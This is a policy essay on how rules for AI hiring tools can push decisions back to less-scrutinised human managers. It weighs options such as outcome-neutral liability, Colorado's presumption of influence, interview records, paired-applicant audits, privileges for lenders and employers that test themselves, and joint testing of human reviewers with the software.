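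One of her examples comes from aviation, where rules allow aircraft to fly as close as 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. She contrasts this with a 2023 California bill that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Governor Newsom vetoed it, then vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024.

A duty to automate would stop the warehouse company from avoiding an audit by returning the work to managers who make twice as many harmful errors. But someone would first have to show that the software was better, and then keep checking that it still was. The aviation rule works partly because regulators set standards for the equipment and trained pilots stay in the cockpit. The rule shows that people can trust a machine that has passed close scrutiny, so it does not support scrutinizing machines less.

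The main reason to demand more of software is that its errors repeat. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers. If managers at each employer wrongly reject 4 percent of them, and the mistakes are unrelated, the total is 400 wrong rejections, but almost no one is wrongly rejected by more than a few employers. If all ten employers use one program that wrongly rejects 2 percent, the total falls to 200, but the same 20 people receive all of those rejections and may not find work at all.

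Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found signs of this in real hiring. They studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a vendor whose software assessed people by how they played online games. Among applicants who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten, more than chance would predict. Human recruiters would also reject some people repeatedly, because a weak applicant may be weak everywhere. But when the researchers ran every model on every applicant, each person would have received at least one recommendation, so no applicant was unsuitable for every position.

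*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, whom one firm after another turned down. He eventually learned that they all used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of his mental health condition. Sharing an algorithm can also hurt employers. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in a 2021 model that firms sharing an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms that each use a less accurate method of their own.

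Software can also leave an applicant with nobody to argue with. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes an interest in knowing who is responsible for a refusal and being able to ask them for an explanation. How much a human decision-maker matters depends on the decision. Crootof and colleagues point out that nobody is owed a human decision before an automated system shoots down an incoming missile, whereas a human judge might be worth keeping in sentencing even if software predicted reoffending more accurately. They add that a right to contest a decision can protect dignity without involving a person in every decision.

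These arguments justify checking software for errors that repeat across employers and giving the people it rejects someone to appeal to, but not checking managers less for ordinary bias or carelessness.

### Rules on the decision, whoever makes it

The simplest design is to regulate the harm regardless of the tool that caused it. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that a candidate who loses a job because of his race suffers the same harm whether the cause is a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a poorly designed algorithm. He praises Utah, where a company cannot defend itself against a consumer protection claim by blaming its AI, and Massachusetts, whose attorney general explained how existing law applies to AI. Utah's law is not entirely neutral, since companies must also disclose when consumers are dealing with generative AI. Ayres and Balkin's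 equal duty of care for AI agents rests on the same idea.

*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* supports a common rule for a different reason. Of the 75 state and federal bills on AI discrimination it surveyed, about 82 percent would regulate the results of AI systems, typically through testing or audits. It argues that if legislators want to correct biased results from software, they should want to correct the same results from people. If disparate impact law were preserved for AI alone, applicants would have much better protection against software than against managers, and employers would have another reason to prefer managers.

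In the warehouse example, a neutral rule without an audit would return the work to the software, which is good only if the software stays accurate. A neutral rule would not help the clinic's patients, who can rarely trace an injury to the chatbot. Lyons observes that companies can test and correct AI in ways that are generally impossible with people. For the same reason, plaintiffs can often prove software's errors more easily than people's, so a neutral rule can still produce unequal penalties.

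A rule on outcomes must also specify which outcomes to count. Across all positions, the pymetrics software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten. Those positions received about 26 percent of Black applicants' applications.

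### Broad coverage with a presumption

Laws that apply only when software does most of the deciding give organizations a reason to add a token human step. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* notes that many risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly automated decisions, so there is reason for laws to cover both. Colorado covers both by presuming that a software score affected the decision if the decision-maker reviewed it, unless the employer can show otherwise.

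One option in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would have accepted proof that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the software's output. Such a record is more convincing than a reviewer's later assurance that the score made no difference. But a recruiter could still write "probably reject" on every file before opening the scores.

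CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, warned that Colorado's broad wording could discourage innovation and disrupt routine business. Removing the cheapest way to avoid an audit can also increase harmful errors if managers' decisions remain almost unexamined. Suppose, in the warehouse example, that an 11-cent human sign-off exempts the software from its 20-dollar audit. The software then costs about 15 dollars per decision, and the company uses it. If legislators remove the exemption, the software costs 35 dollars again while the manager still costs 27, so the company moves the work to the manager. Harmful errors then double, provided that the unaudited software was as accurate as the audited software.

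### Records and reasons for people's decisions

Structured interviews make managers' hiring decisions easier to examine. Every applicant for a job answers the same questions, and the interviewer scores each answer on a fixed scale. An investigator can then compare the scores across applicants and managers. Industrial psychologists have generally found that these interviews also predict job performance better than unplanned conversations.

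A short written reason helps the person who was turned down. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who commented on Colorado's draft rules, describes an applicant with four recorded months of experience for a job that requires twelve. The applicant learns nothing useful if the employer cites only "employment information", but can check the record or dispute how the employer counted if given the two numbers. Thornhill also asks for records, made at the time, of what a human decision-maker considered. The same requirement would suit decisions made without software.

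An employer can check quality by sampling. Suppose a second recruiter reviews a random sample of 50 of 460 rejected applications without seeing the original decisions. At five minutes each and 40 dollars an hour, this costs about 167 dollars, compared with roughly 1,500 for all 460. If one rejection in ten was a mistake, the sample would include at least one mistake more than 99 percent of the time, though the second recruiter might not recognize it. The sample would be too small to reveal most differences between racial groups, so the employer would have to combine samples from many hiring rounds.

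In the cost model, records raise the compliance cost of a manager's decision and the chance of proving an error. If records cost 5 dollars per decision and raised that chance from 5 to 30 percent, each of the warehouse manager's decisions would cost the company 42 dollars instead of 27. Audited software, at 35 dollars, would then be cheaper, so the company would switch back to it.

Recording human judgement has drawbacks. Five minutes of notes per applicant may be reasonable for a large employer but annoying for a café that hires two people a year. Managers who know that a lawyer may read their notes can write a vague reason, such as "not the best fit", on every file. Recordings of interviews may capture an applicant's health problems or family plans, and they also let the employer monitor its managers closely. Lobel thinks that law gives privacy too much weight and that avoiding exclusion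 often requires more complete data. That is a good argument for collecting data on race and sex separately to test for gaps, but a weaker one for filming every interview. An auditor could answer most questions using scores, a brief reason and the time spent, and recording these would be far less intrusive.

### Fictitious applicants

Outsiders can test an employer without knowing whether a person or a program reads the applications. They send pairs of fictitious applications that differ systematically in one respect, such as the race a name suggests, and compare the replies. The employer loses some time on the fictitious applications but has no new paperwork, and discrimination becomes easier to detect whether a person or a program makes the decisions.

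Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They chose up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. They sent each job four pairs of applications. In each pair, one application had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively white name.

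Employers contacted 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9 percent of the rate for Black applicants. The gap varied greatly between companies, and the 20 percent of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women were contacted equally often on average, but some companies favoured men and others women. Applicants whose graduation dates implied that they were over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to hear back.

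The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method meant to keep false positives to about one in twenty. They needed many applications to do this. At a company with 125 jobs, 500 applications had Black names, so a gap of 2.1 percentage points meant only about ten fewer replies. A regulator who sent 20 pairs of applications to a small employer could not tell such a gap from chance.

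Some of the results bear on how to supervise people. Racial gaps were much smaller at companies whose replies came from the same few phone numbers, which suggests centralized recruiting. They were also smaller at federal contractors, which at the time faced government audits of their hiring. These are correlations, and such companies may differ in other ways. The gaps varied little with the outside firm that ran a company's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening software explains the differences between companies.

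Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that, unlike at pymetrics, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the decisions were unrelated. This supports the argument about scale but doesn't prove it, because fictitious applicants with randomly assigned details probably differ less in ability than real ones.

Federal agencies have used testers themselves. HR Daily Advisor's *Government Expanding Use of Undercover Testers* (1998) reported that the EEOC was paying outside vendors to conduct tests and that the agency supervising federal contractors was expanding its own programme. In guidance from the 1990s, the EEOC said that testers and the organizations that send them may challenge the discrimination they encounter. But Kline and colleagues describe the legal standing of such organizations as unresolved. They are also unsure whether statistics from an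 experiment like theirs could win a case alone, though investigators could use them to decide where to look.

The method misses rules that harm a group while treating both applicants in a pair alike. If a company requires a degree that the job does not need, both fictitious applicants can have one, and the test will not detect the harm. The experiment also stopped at the first contact, so it could not detect bias at the interview. Online games and video interviews are harder to test with invented people, and sentencing cannot be tested this way because the defendants must be real.

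### Protecting firms that test themselves

A company that tests its own decisions may create evidence against itself. Suppose the warehouse company tests its software and halves the rate of harmful errors to 1 percent, but applicants can use the test records to prove every remaining error instead of half of them. The expected penalty stays at 10 dollars per decision (0.01 × 1 × 1,000), so the company gains nothing from paying for the test, although the harm to applicants falls by 10 dollars per decision. If applicants could not use the test records, the expected penalty would fall to 5 dollars.

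The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997) put into effect a legal privilege for US lenders that voluntarily test their own compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.15*, the privilege covers tests that produce new information, such as sending fictitious borrowers to a branch. Government agencies and borrowers generally cannot use the results to prove that the lender violated the Act.

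In return, a lender that finds a likely violation must correct it, which might mean changing a policy, retraining or disciplining staff, or compensating an applicant. If someone challenges the privilege, a judge can inspect the results in private to decide whether the correction was adequate. The lender loses the privilege if it discloses the results voluntarily.

The privilege protects tests of people better than tests of software. A lender can send fictitious customers to a loan officer and keep the results confidential, but it has no such protection if it checks its scoring model's past decisions for a racial gap, because a statistical analysis of existing loan files does not qualify. Running invented applications through the model would be more likely to qualify, since it creates new data. The privilege also does not apply to a lawsuit brought only under state fair lending law. State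 law may be the greatest legal risk for a lender that analyzes its past decisions, since the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in July.

Confidentiality can also protect a wrongdoer. Suppose testers find that a branch officer discourages Black customers from applying. The lender can keep the privilege by disciplining the officer and changing its training. It need not search old files for customers the officer already harmed, so they may never find out. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many lenders would not test at all without the privilege.

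Correcting a hiring tool carries a separate legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates had qualified at roughly twice the rate of Black and Hispanic candidates. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who sued, because the city lacked a strong basis for believing that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* proposes reading *Ricci* narrowly, so that employers may still adjust a tool before they use it, or later if they do not upset the settled expectations of actual applicants. Whether *Ricci* is read narrowly or broadly, the warehouse company would be safest if it tested its software on last year's applications and made any changes before the next hiring round. Keeping the test confidential would not remove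 the risk, because the lawsuit would be over the change to the software.

### Testing the person and the software together

Crootof and colleagues warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for the software's weaknesses and expect the strengths of both. An experiment by Green and Chen (2019) suggests why this can fail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that participants decided pretrial cases with or without a risk score, and that the score did not make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial gap between defendants.

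Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the whole process instead. Lawmakers, or the company that designs the process, should first state what the person is there to do. A person meant to correct errors needs the power to change the result, while one meant to explain the result needs only to understand it. A person who is there only to take the blame needs neither the power nor the understanding, which is a good reason to make companies state the purpose openly.

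Industries in which failures can kill people offer models for designing oversight. US railway rules require designers of automatic train controls to give operators adequate warning before they must act, and to use no more than seven colours on a display. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later check those assumptions against experience. Since the Three Mile Island accident, some applicants to build nuclear reactors have had to design control rooms around research on how people work. Makers of certain medical devices must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively.

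Employers could run a similar test. Venkatasubramanian (2023) recommended at an EEOC hearing that developers of hiring systems test how the technology interacts with its human reviewers (*Prepared Statements Annotated*). Suppose the warehouse company gives a recruiter 200 old applications and attaches wrong recommendations to 20 of them. The recruiter corrects 3 of the 20 but also overturns 9 of the 180 correct ones, so the process ends with 26 errors, compared with 20 without review. A rule that credited the company for having a reviewer would reward it for a step that added six errors.

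Under this approach, a company no longer saves anything by adding a token sign-off, because it must show that the combination of human and AI works. The approach also draws attention to pressures on the reviewer that a test may miss. Crootof and colleagues describe an algorithm that many US states use to flag patients who may be misusing opioids. Its maker insists that the score does not replace a doctor's judgement, but a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high-risk score may face prosecution.

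Such regulation is expensive, and Crootof and colleagues accept that it will not always be worthwhile. Counting train crashes is also easier than agreeing on whether a hiring decision was fair. Rules can leave neither the software's maker nor its user clearly responsible, a weakness Crootof and colleagues identified in the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act. The final act does more by requiring organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Colorado has moved the other way, with a new law that omits the old one's mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026). A test of people together with software also does not cover a manager who uses no software.

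### Counting decisions before and after a rule

Judging these designs properly requires knowing how much work they shift between AI and people. A regulator could ask a sample of employers how they decided each application before and after a rule took effect, and ask the same of employers in a neighbouring state without the rule. The table shows invented results for such a survey.

| Who decided | State with the rule: before | After | Neighbouring state: before | After |
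|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 10% | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| Manager with software's advice | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Software with human sign-off | 20% | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Software alone | 50% | 10% | 50% | 40% |

Decisions by managers alone rose by 20 percentage points in the state with the rule and by 5 points in the neighboring state. If both states would otherwise have followed the same trend, the rule accounts for 15 of the 20 points. It also moved another 15 points of decisions to software with human sign-off. A regulator who looked only at decisions made by software alone would see a large fall and might conclude that people had taken over the work, even though in half of those cases they might be doing little more than clicking to approve.

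As with insurers' claim reviews, the time spent on each file and the rate of disagreement with the software would help to show the difference. Vendors can supply some of this data. Pymetrics, for example, gave Bommasani and colleagues applicants' scores across many employers, under an agreement that did not let the company veto their research. Vendors' logs show what the software recommended but not how recruiters handled the recommendations, so employers would have to provide the rest. The data should cover employers that consider themselves exempt, because they are the most likely to have switched.

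Researchers need to collect baseline figures early because employers may change their practices before a rule begins. In early December 2026, less than a month remained to do this before the new rules in Colorado and California applied, though old logs might supply some of the missing figures. The EU's rules for hiring tools start later, which leaves time to collect a proper baseline. Even good figures would show only whether work went to AI or to people. To learn whether applicants were better off, researchers would also need to compare errors and outcomes.

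### One employer and its remaining exits

Suppose the warehouse company's state adopts all of these designs, and the company's recruiter still reads only the top 40 of 500 ranked applications. The company can try to reduce the scrutiny it faces.

| What the company does | What still applies | What it may escape |
|---|---|---|
| Has the recruiter approve the 460 rejections with a click | The presumption, and the test of recruiter and software together | Little, unless token notes satisfy the regulator |
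| Gives every application to managers | Outcome rules, interview scores, sampled review and fictitious applicants | Duties specific to software, and often detection if each manager hires only a few people |
| Replaces the ranking with written summaries | Outcome rules and fictitious applicants | A coverage rule that exempts summaries |
| Hands the screening to a staffing agency | Outcome rules, if the company remains responsible for the agency's choices | Duties that fall only on whoever operates the software |
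| Replaces the software with a degree requirement | Disparate impact claims | Detection by fictitious applicants |
| Hires friends of its current staff | Discrimination law, and checks of its workforce against the local labour market | Fictitious applicants, and most records of who was passed over |

Giving the work to managers no longer saves money, because the new records make their errors easier to prove. The company might still choose managers because it values their judgement, but it would pay for more of their mistakes.

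Summaries are harder to oversee if the state exempts them, as Colorado does. Testing with fictitious applicants could show whether the summaries differ for Black and white names, but not whether they regularly leave out relevant experience for everyone.

Legislators have not always considered who should carry the duties when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the result. The Colorado Department of Law asked this question in August. If only the agency is responsible, an employer can avoid the duties by hiring an agency. If both are responsible, each may leave the checking to the other unless the law assigns specific tasks.

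Hiring through friends may be the hardest way of avoiding oversight to prevent. Staff who recommend people like themselves can exclude whole groups without anyone rejecting an application. Investigators cannot use fictitious applicants to test hiring for a job that nobody advertises. There may also be no software to audit, and people who never heard about the opening will have no interview scores to compare. An investigator would have to start with who works there, using the kind of workforce data that the EEOC has proposed to stop collecting.
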